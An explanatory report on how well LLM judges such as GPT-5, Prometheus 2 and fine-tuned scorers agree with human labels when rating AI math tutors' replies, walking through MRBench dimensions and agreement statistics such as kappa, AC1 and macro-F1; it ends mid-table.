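# How far automatic judges agree when they score AI tutoring, and when their scores can be trusted

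## What does an automatic judge of tutoring score, and how is its agreement measured?

AI tutors are programs that hold a written conversation with a student and try to help with a problem. Most recent ones run on large language models (LLMs). Developers want to know whether a new version teaches better than the old one. Teachers can read and grade the conversations, but this is slow and expensive, and it has to be repeated for every new model. Many teams therefore use an LLM judge, which is an LLM asked to score or compare texts, in this case the tutor's replies.

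An automatic judge usually scores one reply by a human or AI tutor, taking into account the conversation before it. It gives a separate mark for each of several teaching qualities, or pedagogical dimensions, such as spotting the student's mistake or giving a useful hint. Researchers then compare some of these marks with human ones. The same marks can show high or low agreement, depending on the statistic used.

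### Why tutor replies are hard to score

A program cannot check a hint the way it checks the answer to a sum, because many different hints would do. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to build automatic scorers for tutoring. In one example, a tutor asks for 5 times 6 and the student answers 50. The tutor points out that 5 times 10 is 50 and asks for another try. That is a sensible reply, but so is asking the student to count up in fives or to explain where the 50 came from. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for maths tutors, is based on the premise that no single approach is best at each turn.

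Older automatic metrics penalize good hints that differ from the reference answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many words and phrases a text shares with that answer. Such metrics are also easy to game. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* that a reply of just "Hello" can inflate the scores.

There is a second difficulty: a fully correct reply can be bad teaching. In the tutoring sessions that Macina and colleagues used as a test, novice tutors tended to hand over the right answer, while expert teachers hinted, asked a question or had the student explain the faulty step. Skill at solving does not bring this restraint with it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematical reasoning, solved 88% of the word problems in their benchmark, yet its replies to students beat a human teacher's only 6% of the time. Llama 3.2-3B solved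 just 60% and won 64% of the time. (An automatic scorer picked the winners, so these figures already lean on the kind of tool whose reliability is in doubt.)

Human labels show the same pattern. Maurya and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the student's mistake in 94% of its replies but gave away the final answer in about 47%. *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on handwritten maths, shows this weakness in a newer model, GPT-5. By the third turn of a conversation, according to an LLM judge, GPT-5 supplied the key insight in 91% of replies and kept to the current step in only 9%.

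Giving answers away can harm students. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) summarises a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with plain GPT-4 did better during practice, but worse than the control group once they lost access to it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm. A judge that rewards correct, clear and complete answers could easily score plain GPT-4 higher than the version with safeguards, so its instructions have to define good teaching.

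### What a judge receives and what it returns

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes all such judges with one scheme. The judge receives an item to score, criteria, a type of evaluation and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result, and it may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In tutoring, the judge also needs the conversation, because a reply such as "Try that step again" may be excellent or useless depending on what the student has just written. A rubric sets out the criteria and the labels that a judge or human rater applies.

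Maurya and colleagues wrote a short and fairly typical prompt. It gives the model the role of a critic reviewing a tutor's work with a student. The model receives the conversation so far, the definition of one dimension, its three possible labels, and the tutor's reply. It must then write one sentence of feedback, followed by a whole number from 1 to 3. On most dimensions 1 means Yes and 3 means No, so a low number is good. This affects how to read the correlations reported later.

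Other rubrics break the task into smaller pieces. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark for tutoring students with challenging behaviours, the judge scores each reply against a checklist of principles that a particular student needs. It gives each principle 0 or 1, with a sentence or two of evidence from the reply. The judge is instructed to accept different approaches for the same point, give no credit for a surface mention, and ignore length, politeness and fluency. If the judge follows these instructions, they directly address the problem that many different replies can be good.

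Yang and colleagues go further and prepare a separate rubric for each of 770 problems. Their annotators used an instructor's explanation from a teaching video to write reference answers that cover only the next step. The judge then compares the reply with those answers on six yes-or-no criteria, one of which fails any reply that continues to the full solution. This leaves less for the judge to decide, but nobody can prepare rubrics this way for live conversations with real students.

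All of these judges give absolute labels, which means they mark one reply at a time against the rubric. A pairwise judge compares two replies to the same student and picks the better one. Pairwise choice suits small differences that are hard to score, but it doesn't show whether either reply was good. Absolute scores and pairwise choices also can't be safely converted into each other. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give reply A a 5 and reply B a 4, yet not pick A when comparing them directly. It may also pick A over B and B over C without picking A over C.

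Forcing a judge to choose between replies can suggest a difference that its scores don't support. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares pairwise choices with scores on a ten-point scale, using the same judges for both. The average scores for two sets of replies differed by 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 points with GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was statistically significant. In pairwise mode, both models still picked winners, but their picks were often unstable.

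Irrelevant features also affect pairwise judgements more than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding irrelevant features that a judge tends to favour flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores. Pairwise judgements can also depend on the order of the two replies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges each pair of chat replies in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no preference for either position, while the small model Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time. None of this evidence comes from tutoring, but it suggests that absolute labels are more stable. Absolute labels also show how often a tutor misses a mistake or gives no usable hint, which is usually what its developer wants to know.

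Judges also differ in their training. A general judge is a general-purpose model, such as a GPT model, that is only prompted to judge. A specialised judge has been trained to evaluate. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known one in *Prometheus*. They objected to GPT-4 as a judge because its workings are closed, its owner can change it without notice, and a moderately large evaluation could cost over $2,000. Starting from 50 rubrics of their own, they had GPT-4 produce 1,000 rubrics and 100,000 replies with feedback and scores, then trained an open model with 13 billion parameters on this data. Prometheus accepts any rubric and returns feedback and a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. It also expects a reference answer worth a 5, which is seldom available in tutoring.

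Some judges are specialised for tutoring. Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score four pedagogical dimensions, partly using labels from a much larger model. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), a toolkit for exploring AI tutors, uses GPT-5, Prometheus and a model fine-tuned for tutoring to judge the same tutor replies, and prompts users to choose which seems more accurate.

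A reward model is a scorer trained on pairs of replies to give the better one a higher number. The automatic scorer of Macina and colleagues is one. It falls between the two formats because it scores one reply at a time, like an absolute judge, but its training depended only on the difference between two scores. A score of 2.6 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another reply to the same student.

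### MRBench and its dimensions

Much of the research on tutoring judges relies on one dataset, MRBench, which Maurya and colleagues released with their taxonomy. It contains 192 conversations about school mathematics, each ending just after the student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Sixty come from Bridge, a collection of real online sessions with elementary-school students, mostly short and about basic arithmetic. The other 132 come from MathDial, in which human teachers worked through middle-school word problems with a student simulated by a language model.

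Seven language models (GPT-4, Gemini, Sonnet, Mistral, Phi-3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1) each wrote one reply to each of the 192 conversations. They were told to answer as an experienced teacher would, in at most one sentence. Every conversation also has an expert human reply, and the 60 from Bridge have a novice reply too. Four trained annotators labelled all 7 × 192 + 192 + 60 = 1,596 replies.

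Each reply gets one of three labels on each of eight dimensions. Five dimensions concern teaching: mistake identification, mistake location, revealing of the answer, providing guidance and actionability. The other three are coherence (whether the reply fits what the student said before), tutor tone and human-likeness. Most dimensions use the labels Yes, To some extent and No. Tone is labelled Encouraging, Neutral or Offensive, and the labels for revealing the answer show whether the reply reveals a correct answer, an incorrect one or none. A tutor's score on a dimension is the share of its replies that received the desired label, which is No for revealing the answer and Encouraging for tone.

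A tutor's response can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Maurya and colleagues observe that the reply "24 x 10 = ?" gives a student something to do but no guidance. GPT-4 scored higher than Mistral on guidance, 76% to 64%, but lower on actionability, 46% to 70%, so which is the better tutor depends on the dimension a developer cares about.

Kochmar and colleagues kept four of the eight for their 2025 competition: mistake identification, mistake location, providing guidance and actionability. They left out human-likeness because current models nearly always sound human. These four have since become the usual set. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), for example, still uses them to describe good tutoring.

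In an invented example, a student writes 3/4 + 1/4 = 4/8. The tutor answers, "Not quite. Do we add the denominators? No, so it is 4/4. Can you see why?"

| Dimension | What it asks | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognise that the student made a mistake? | Yes | "Not quite" |
| Mistake location | Does it point to a real mistake and where it lies? | Yes | It names the adding of denominators |
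| Providing guidance | Does it offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint or explanation? | To some extent | The rule is right, but the reason for it is missing |
| Actionability | Is the student's next step clear? | To some extent | The student can think about "why", but has nothing left to work out |

Only the bottom two labels are easy to dispute. The MRBench rubric reserves "To some extent" for guidance that is wrong or incomplete, so a rater could fairly argue that telling a student not to add denominators is complete enough for a Yes. Another could call the reply actionable because explaining why is itself a next step.

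The tutor also gave the answer away and answered its own question. MRBench records this under "revealing of the answer", with the label for a correct revealed answer. A rater who scores only the usual four dimensions does not record it, unless they count it under guidance. Kochmar and colleagues write in their description of guidance that a good tutor should not reveal the answer immediately, but the one-line definition in the MRBench prompt omits this. They also report a lenient score, which merges "Yes" with "To some extent". The fractions reply passes all four dimensions under lenient scoring.

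MRBench covers only mathematics tutoring in English. It scores one reply at a time, and only replies that come right after a student's mistake, so it doesn't measure skills such as introducing a new topic well.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with human reference labels, which come from one rater or from the majority of several. The medical-statistics paper *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes validity, which is agreement with a gold standard, from reliability, which is agreement between two raters when no gold standard exists. The same formulas measure both, so a high number may mean only that two judges share labeling habits.

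The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies that two judges label the same way. Suppose two judges label 100 replies for mistake identification. Both say Yes to 80, both say No to 4, and they split on the other 16, so they agree on 84%. But each judge says Yes to at least 80 replies, and two judges who say Yes that often would often agree even without looking at the replies.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

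kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what the two judges would reach if each kept its own label frequencies but handed the labels out at random. Let the 16 split replies fall evenly, 8 each way. Each judge then says Yes to 88 replies and No to 12. By chance both would say Yes 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time and both would say No 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time, which makes 78.9% in all. The judges' 84% is 5.1 points above that, out of a possible 21.1, and kappa is 0.24. (If all 16 splits go the same way, it is 0.29.) A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A common rule of thumb takes values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as poor.

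Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Had the same judges agreed on 42 Yes and 42 No, again with 16 disagreements split evenly, raw agreement would still be 84% and kappa would be 0.68. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in which three people classified 57 medical trials. On one question they agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly every trial belonged in the same category. Zec and colleagues say the effect becomes visible once one label covers more than about 60% of cases. Tutoring data can easily exceed that level. In the competition's test set, the most common label for mistake identification covers 74% of replies.

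Zec and colleagues recommend a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates. In the 80/4/16 example, AC1 is 0.80. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reports AC1 for this reason in a check where two people reviewed a GPT-5-mini judge's scores.

AC1 does not seem to always be the better choice for tutoring, although Zec and colleagues suggest that it may be. In the example, at least one judge said No to 20 replies, but both said No to only 4 of them. If No means that the tutor missed the student's mistake, a developer most wants to find the No replies, and the two judges mostly pick different ones. This disagreement is easier to see from the kappa of 0.24 than from the AC1 of 0.80. The four counts would be more useful to a reader than either number alone.

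The gap between raw agreement and kappa also appears in real judges. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 general judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 human comparisons between chat replies. Raw agreement with the human choice ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, so 85% agreement on that benchmark goes with a kappa of about 0.5. Chance explains only part of the difference, because the raw figure also leaves out the comparisons that humans called a tie.

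Plain kappa treats all mismatches equally, so "Yes" against "To some extent" counts as much as "Yes" against "No". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a three-label scale, a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one. *SocraticRepair* (2026), a study of tutoring in program debugging, reports linearly weighted kappa for its six graded qualities and plain kappa for the yes-or-no question of whether the tutor disclosed the solution too early. Weighted and plain values from different papers are not comparable, though papers often call both "kappa".

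### Correlation

Many papers report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same for ranks. Either can be high even when the scores don't match. If one judge gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, even though the judges never agree and plain kappa is slightly below zero.

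Whether this matters depends on how the scores will be used. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compares LLM scores with those of eight experienced maths tutors and finds a Spearman's correlation of 0.71 for overall quality. It uses this measure because the study mainly examined how replies compared with one another. Spearman's correlation is a reasonable choice for ranking replies under a single judge, but it would be a poor one for a developer who plans to release any tutor that scores above 4, since a judge whose scores are two points too high would pass nearly everything.

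Correlation can also mislead in tutoring data when human and judge scores run in opposite directions. The MRBench prompt numbers Yes as 1 and No as 3, while Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus on scores where higher is better. If a researcher codes the human Yes as 3 and forgets to reverse the judge's scores from the MRBench prompt, perfect agreement gives a correlation of −1.

Correlation can also mislead when the scores vary little. Human annotators gave GPT-4 a Yes for mistake identification on 181 of its 192 MRBench replies, so a correlation for that tutor alone depends mostly on the other 11. If a judge answered Yes to all 192, the correlation would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

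### Accuracy and macro-F1

When researchers treat the human label as the right answer, they often treat the judge as a classifier. Accuracy is then the share of replies to which the judge gives the same label as the human. It has the same weakness as raw agreement. If humans label 100 replies as 80 Yes, 10 To some extent and 10 No, a judge that always answers Yes has an accuracy of 0.80.

Macro-F1 is low for a judge that always answers Yes. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of it that were correct, and recall is the share of replies deserving it that received it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. On Yes, this judge has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. On the two labels it never uses, its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 averages the three F1 values equally, however many replies deserve each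 label, so the judge's macro-F1 is 0.30. Its kappa is exactly 0.

Kochmar and colleagues used macro-F1 as their main measure. They also published the scores, shown below, of a baseline that gives every reply in the test set the most common label.

| Dimension | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.736 | 0.283 |
| Mistake location | 0.581 | 0.245 |
| Providing guidance | 0.531 | 0.231 |
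| Actionability | 0.492 | 0.220 |

An accuracy of 0.74 is therefore no better than a constant answer on mistake identification, but 25 points better on actionability. The constant answer scores higher under the lenient version, which merges Yes and To some extent. On mistake identification, it then reaches an accuracy of 0.826 and a macro-F1 of 0.452. A lenient score will therefore look like an improvement over a strict one even when the judge has not changed.

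Macro-F1 can be unstable when some labels are rare. In the 80/10/10 example, each rare label has ten replies, so judging one of them differently changes that label's recall by ten percentage points. On a small set of replies, a handful of cases can reverse the ranking of two judges. Macro-F1 also gives no credit for near misses, unlike weighted kappa.

Pairwise judges, which choose the better of two replies, need a different chance baseline. Macina and colleagues tested their judge on 482 pairs, each with a novice's reply and an expert's improved version, and counted how often it preferred the expert's. Random guessing would pick the expert's version in about 241 pairs.

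## How closely do GPT-family models and Prometheus match human labels?

On the four usual dimensions, GPT-5 agrees with human labels moderately well, and Prometheus 2, the 2024 successor to Prometheus, agrees poorly. In a December 2025 comparison, GPT-5 matched the human label for 66% of replies on average, and Prometheus 2 for 47%. A program that always gave the most common label would have matched 59%.

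Two other results are easy to misread. In an earlier test, Prometheus 2 and another judge did even worse, and tended to give lower scores to replies that the human annotators rated higher. In a 2026 test, GPT-5-mini appeared to do far better, picking the better of two replies 94% of the time.

### The first MRBench test

Maurya and colleagues tested two judges, Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, when they introduced MRBench in December 2024. They chose Prometheus 2 partly because its developers had trained it to evaluate text. Llama-3.1-8B is a small general-purpose model. It was also one of the tutors, so it scored its own replies too. Both judges received the prompt described earlier, in which 1 usually means Yes and 3 means No. Neither received a reference answer.

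For each tutor and dimension, the researchers computed Pearson's correlation between each judge's scores and the human labels. Excluding human-likeness, 54 of each judge's 63 correlations were negative. The lowest were −0.72 for Prometheus 2 and −0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, both for guidance in the novice tutors' replies. On human-likeness, almost all correlations were positive, but none exceeded 0.18.

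The table shows the correlations for mistake identification, next to the share of each tutor's replies that human annotators labelled Yes.

| Tutor | Human label Yes | Prometheus 2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 29% | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| Novice human | 43% | −0.37 | −0.42 |
| Gemini | 63% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Expert human | 76% | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Sonnet | 85% | −0.11 | −0.07 |
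| Mistral | 93% | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 94% | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94% | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Maurya and colleagues concluded that the judges were unreliable on the teaching dimensions. They suggested that Prometheus 2 had no training on these dimensions and that both models had a limited understanding of teaching. They also called the experiment preliminary because it used one prompt and two judges.

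Limited understanding doesn't explain the strongest correlations. A judge that cannot recognise good guidance should give scores that have almost no correlation with the human labels. With 192 replies, about 95% of chance correlations would fall between −0.14 and 0.14, and the −0.67 for Phi-3 is far outside that range. Both judges must have picked up something in Phi-3's replies that the human annotators also saw, but the judges' scores came out reversed.

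### Was the scale reversed?

A reversed scale could have produced this, but that is an inference, because Maurya and colleagues report no second run with the numbers swapped. The reversal could have happened in two ways.

The judges may have treated high scores as good despite the rubric. Kim and colleagues trained the first Prometheus on scores where 5 is best, and Prometheus 2 probably follows the same convention. Llama-3.1-8B had no such training, but most rating scales in ordinary text also use higher numbers for better ratings.

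The reversal may instead have happened in the analysis, possibly through the coding error described earlier, in which a human Yes becomes a high number but the judge's Yes stays a 1. The paper does not describe how the researchers converted the human labels into numbers.

The two judges' correlations with human labels are close for most tutors and dimensions, although only Prometheus 2 was trained as an evaluator. This similarity suggests a common cause, such as the prompt or the label conversion they shared, because a peculiarity of Prometheus 2 could not explain it.

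The human-likeness correlations are weak evidence against a reversal. Human-likeness used the same numbering, with Yes as 1, so a reversal should have made its correlations negative too. They were not negative, but they are so small that the judges hardly tracked human-likeness in either direction.

For revealing the answer, the desired label, No, already has the highest number. A judge that treated high scores as good would have followed the rubric by accident, so its correlations with the human labels should have been positive. They were negative for all nine tutors with both judges, and as low as −0.77. This is evidence against the idea that the judges ignored the numbering. A reversal in the analysis fits better, because coding every human Yes as high and every No as low would make the correlations negative on this dimension too. Neither explanation accounts for the human-likeness results.

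Some of the correlations are close to zero because nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose a strict judge flags the 11 GPT-4 replies that annotators did not label Yes for mistake identification, plus 29 that they did. If all labels other than Yes are merged into one category, the judge's correlation with the human labels is only 0.48, even though it caught all 11.

This doesn't explain the results for Gemini, whose labels were well mixed. Annotators gave it a Yes on 63% of replies for mistake identification, 40% for location and 38% for guidance, yet Prometheus 2's correlations on these dimensions were 0.02, 0.09 and −0.16. Reversing the scale wouldn't help much either, because Prometheus 2's correlations would still not exceed 0.24 on any dimension for Gemini, Sonnet, Mistral, GPT-4 or Llama-3.1-405B.

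A reversal would mainly improve the results for Phi-3 and the novices, whose bad replies are easy to spot. Phi-3 was often incoherent, and novices wrote things like "this is a good try". The 2025 competition also suggests that Phi-3's replies are easier to judge. Kochmar and colleagues found that the teams' labels differed from the human ones for 18% of Phi-3's replies and 41% of Gemini's. So the practical conclusion of the first test holds for most of the tutors, but its negative correlations are poor evidence that the judges prefer bad teaching.

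A developer would also want to know whether a judge would put the nine tutors in the right order. The test doesn't show this, because each correlation covers only one tutor's replies.

### GPT-5 and Prometheus 2 on 1,547 replies

*AITutor-EvalKit* provides a clearer test because it reports how often each judge chose the human label. It uses the competition's test set of 191 conversations and 1,547 replies. Besides GPT-5 and Prometheus 2, it tests LoMTL, a model with only 2 billion parameters that the toolkit's developers fine-tuned on the competition's development data.

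Each cell below gives accuracy, then macro-F1. The column for the most common label repeats the baseline of Kochmar and colleagues.

| Dimension | Most common label | Prometheus 2 | GPT-5 | LoMTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.74 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.66 |
| Mistake location | 0.58 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.55 |
| Providing guidance | 0.53 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.54 |
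| Actionability | 0.49 / 0.22 | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.65 |
| Average | 0.59 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.60 |

Prometheus 2 is less accurate than the constant answer on all four dimensions, by 22 points on guidance. Its labels may still be useful, because a constant answer can never identify a bad reply.

Macro-F1 helps separate the two cases. With three labels, a judge that ignores the replies can expect a macro-F1 of at most about 0.33, which it reaches by assigning labels at random in the same proportions as the humans. Prometheus 2 is at that level on guidance and clearly above it on the other three dimensions, so its labels on those three have some positive relationship to the human labels.

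Prometheus 2's macro-F1 of 0.48 on mistake identification is another reason to doubt the negative correlations in the first test, because a judge that really tended to call good replies bad should not score that high. The comparison isn't exact, because the test set is different and the paper prints only LoMTL's prompt, so Prometheus 2 may have used a different scale.

GPT-5 does much better, but unevenly. Its accuracy is higher than the constant answer's by 17 points on guidance, 10 on location and 9 on actionability, but 7 points lower on mistake identification.

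The last result implies that GPT-5 withheld a Yes from many replies that the humans accepted. It mislabelled about 33% of all replies on this dimension, but only 26% lacked a human Yes. Even if it mislabelled all of those, it must also have rejected 9% of the replies with a human Yes. The true share must be well above 9%, because a judge that mislabelled every reply without a human Yes could not have a macro-F1 of 0.53, and it could be as high as 45%. A developer who relied on GPT-5 here could therefore try to fix a tutor that was already pointing out mistakes.

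Of the four dimensions, automatic judges usually match human labels best on mistake identification. Kochmar and colleagues report an average match of about 81% on it across all competition entries, compared with less than 60% on guidance. GPT-5 does better on guidance than on mistake identification. Its macro-F1 of 0.61 on guidance is higher than the 0.58 scored by the best of 105 competition submissions.

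GPT-4.1, an older model, did nearly as well as GPT-5 on two dimensions when used within a more elaborate system. *K-NLPers at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system reached a macro-F1 of 0.59 on location and 0.56 on guidance. GPT-5 scored 0.58 and 0.61. For guidance, the GPT-4.1 system split the rubric into smaller questions and passed the answers to a trained classifier, so it wasn't purely a prompted judge.

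These judges should not be expected to match the human labels perfectly, because humans disagree too. Six of the competition's organisers labelled the same 83 replies, and their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.64. If kappa were 0.64 on every dimension, the label frequencies in the test set would imply that two humans agree on roughly 85% of replies for mistake identification, 81% for location, 79% for guidance and 78% for actionability. By this rough estimate, GPT-5 is 9 percentage points below human agreement on guidance and about 20 below on actionability.

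LoMTL roughly matches the human estimate on mistake identification but is 16 points below it on guidance. It has an advantage over the general judges because it was trained on labels from the same annotation scheme and many of the same annotators. It could learn from those labels how these annotators use "To some extent", which GPT-5 had to infer from a prompt.

LoMTL also has a serious weakness that its average does not show. Across the four dimensions, it correctly gave 3,106 Yes labels and 1,057 No labels. Based on the label frequencies in the test set, it found about 86% of the human Yes labels, 59% of the No labels and only around a third of the "To some extent" labels. Its developers observe that it gives Yes too readily. A team using it to find bad replies would miss many of them.

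The choice between GPT-5 and LoMTL therefore depends on the dimension. LoMTL matches human labels much more closely on mistake identification and actionability, while GPT-5 matches them more closely on guidance. Their accuracies on location differ by one point, which is too small to matter. Given their accuracies on mistake identification, the two judges must label at least 19% of replies differently.

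### What 14 users thought of the judges

*AITutor-EvalKit* also had 14 people try the three judges. All had a master's degree or a PhD or were studying for a master's, and 11 had some teaching experience. They browsed at least five of ten conversations, rated tutor replies as helpful or not, and looked at the judges' labels. Afterwards they estimated how often they had agreed with each judge, from "almost never" to "almost always".

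Most participants thought LoMTL was more accurate than both GPT-5 and Prometheus 2. Majorities said they agreed with LoMTL and with GPT-5 more than half of the time, although "about half" was a more common answer for GPT-5. Participants tended to say they agreed with Prometheus 2 less than half of the time when it scored a single reply, but more than half of the time when it compared two tutors.

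The order broadly matches the accuracy figures, but the study adds little support for them. If 14 people chose at random, LoMTL would win by 9 to 5 or more about one time in five. Participants also saw LoMTL first, and the questionnaire identified it as the fine-tuned model. Most importantly, they saw a judge's label before deciding whether they agreed with it. A plausible label is easy to accept, especially on a dimension where two answers are defensible. A stronger study would have had participants label the replies before seeing the judges' labels.

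### Why GPT-5-mini scored 94% on pairs

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* reports a much higher figure for GPT-5-mini, a smaller GPT model. The model scored replies from 1 to 5 on scaffolding, which means helping a student towards a solution step by step without handing it over. The paper checks these scores on 550 pairs of replies, each with one good and one poor example of scaffolding, by counting how often the good one got the higher score.

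GPT-5-mini scored the better reply higher in 516 of 550 pairs, gave both replies the same score in 32, and scored the poor reply higher in 2. The reported accuracy of 93.8% counts ties as misses. With ties excluded, GPT-5-mini was right in 516 of 518 pairs, or 99.6%.

However, the pairs, which come from the data Macina and colleagues built to train their reward model, were unusually clear-cut. The 2026 paper calls them human-labelled, but the labels came from applying a rule to existing annotations, and nobody had compared the two replies directly. A reply could count as good if it asked a guiding question or probed the student's understanding, and as poor if it contained part of the solution or met fewer of the desired criteria.

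GPT-5-mini's rubric rewards nearly the same features. A reply gets a 1 if it states the answer and asks no guiding question, and a 5 if it withholds the answer and asks a precise question about the student's error. The researchers derived this rubric partly from the benchmark that uses the reward model. They also adjusted it on 100 conversations, some of them from MathDial, a source of the reward model's data. The 93.8% is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can distinguish replies that ask a guiding question from replies that state the answer, but much weaker evidence that it can judge subtler differences in teaching.

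Some errors also reduce a judge's accuracy on three-way labels but not on pairs. Suppose humans label one reply Yes and another "To some extent", while a strict judge labels them "To some extent" and No. The judge still ranks the better reply first, so it gets the pair right, but both its labels are wrong. This kind of error could lower GPT-5's accuracy on mistake identification without affecting its choices between replies.

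The rule also leaves out the hard cases, because it forms a pair only when one reply meets more criteria than the other. A judge that picks at random gets half of all pairs right, but only a third of three-way labels.

GPT models do far worse when the two replies are close in quality. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) gave each MRBench reply a total score based on its human labels, with more weight on dimensions such as guidance. Annotators then compared pairs of replies directly. For each conversation, they judged all the pairs with similar totals, about ten on average, and only three to five pairs with a wider gap.

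On 337 of these pairs, GPT-4.1 matched the human preference 64% of the time with its best prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 66%, and combining all three models gave 67%. Petukhova and Kochmar judged this agreement too low for labelling data at scale.

The human annotators found the same pairs hard. In the subset that all four judged, they agreed perfectly on the 22 pairs with a wide gap, but their kappa was only 0.62 on the 64 close pairs. GPT-5-mini is newer than the three models in this test, so part of the difference between 64% and 94% may come from improvements in the models, but the difficulty also differs too much for the two numbers to show a trend.

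One of their examples shows that choosing the preferred reply and giving the right labels are partly different tasks. A student had answered 99 when asked for 6 times 9 + 2. The first tutor reply explained the order of operations and asked for another try, and it received the best label on every dimension. The second praised the student and asked only, "What was your first step?" It lost marks because it didn't locate the mistake, but the annotators preferred it because it left more of the thinking to the student. A judge that reproduced the MRBench labels perfectly would have picked the first reply.

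Judges can also score poorly when one reply is clearly better. Macina and colleagues gave several prompted judges pairs of expert and novice replies, and GPT-4o-mini and Prometheus 2 each preferred the expert's reply less than 70% of the time, even with detailed teaching criteria. Petukhova and Kochmar consider these pairs fairly easy because the novices often wrote generic feedback such as "try again". Macina and colleagues' reward model chose the expert's reply 84% of the time. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* compares GPT-5-mini's 93.8% with that figure but acknowledges that the two tests used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is the better judge.

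### Newer judges

No one appears to have published an MRBench test of a judge newer than GPT-5. Two education benchmarks from summer 2026 suggest that newer or different models can come close to human agreement on other tasks.

*ELBench* (2026) used a judge from the Qwen family to score open-ended work such as instructional replies and generated teaching material. The judge's average kappa with the human reference labels was 0.83, compared with 0.86 between the humans. Both figures are quadratically weighted, so they can't be compared with the plain kappas reported for MRBench.

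*L2-Bench* (2026), which covers second-language teaching, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 with human raters on 48 tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 did best when given a reference, with 91% accuracy and a kappa of 0.75. That is a strong result, but a judge of live tutoring seldom has such a reference.

Neither benchmark has judges decide whether a one-sentence hint identified a child's arithmetic mistake, so they can't replace a new run on MRBench. Such a run would take little work because the competition's 1,547 test replies are public. However, the replies and their labels may be in newer models' training data, so a fresh set of human labels would be the safer test.

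## Do models trained to score tutoring do better?

Trained scorers usually match human labels better than prompted models do, as long as the test data resemble their training data. In the 2025 competition, training helped a lot with actionability, somewhat with mistake identification, and very little with mistake location and guidance. Researchers have rarely checked whether the advantage holds for new tutors, new subjects or longer conversations.

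Most trained scorers are either classifiers or reward models. A classifier learns from replies that humans have labelled and returns a label for one dimension. A reward model learns from pairs of replies and returns one number for overall quality.

### Classifiers and the 2025 competition

To train a classifier, researchers show a language model a conversation, a tutor reply and the definition of a dimension. The model predicts Yes, To some extent or No. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the label a human gave more likely. After a few passes through the data, the researchers test the model on replies it has not seen.

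The BEA 2025 Shared Task competition gave more than 50 teams the same data. Kochmar and colleagues released 300 conversations with 2,476 labelled replies, then a test set without labels. About three quarters of the conversations came from MathDial and the rest from Bridge. Teams could add any data or models and submit up to five sets of predictions for each dimension.

The labels were unbalanced. In the development data, 78% of replies were labeled Yes for mistake identification and 53% for actionability. Some teams repeated examples with rare labels, some dropped examples with common ones, and others had language models write new examples.

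The table shows the best test result on each measure. Different teams sometimes hold the best scores within a row.

| Dimension | Strict macro-F1 | Strict accuracy | Lenient macro-F1 | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
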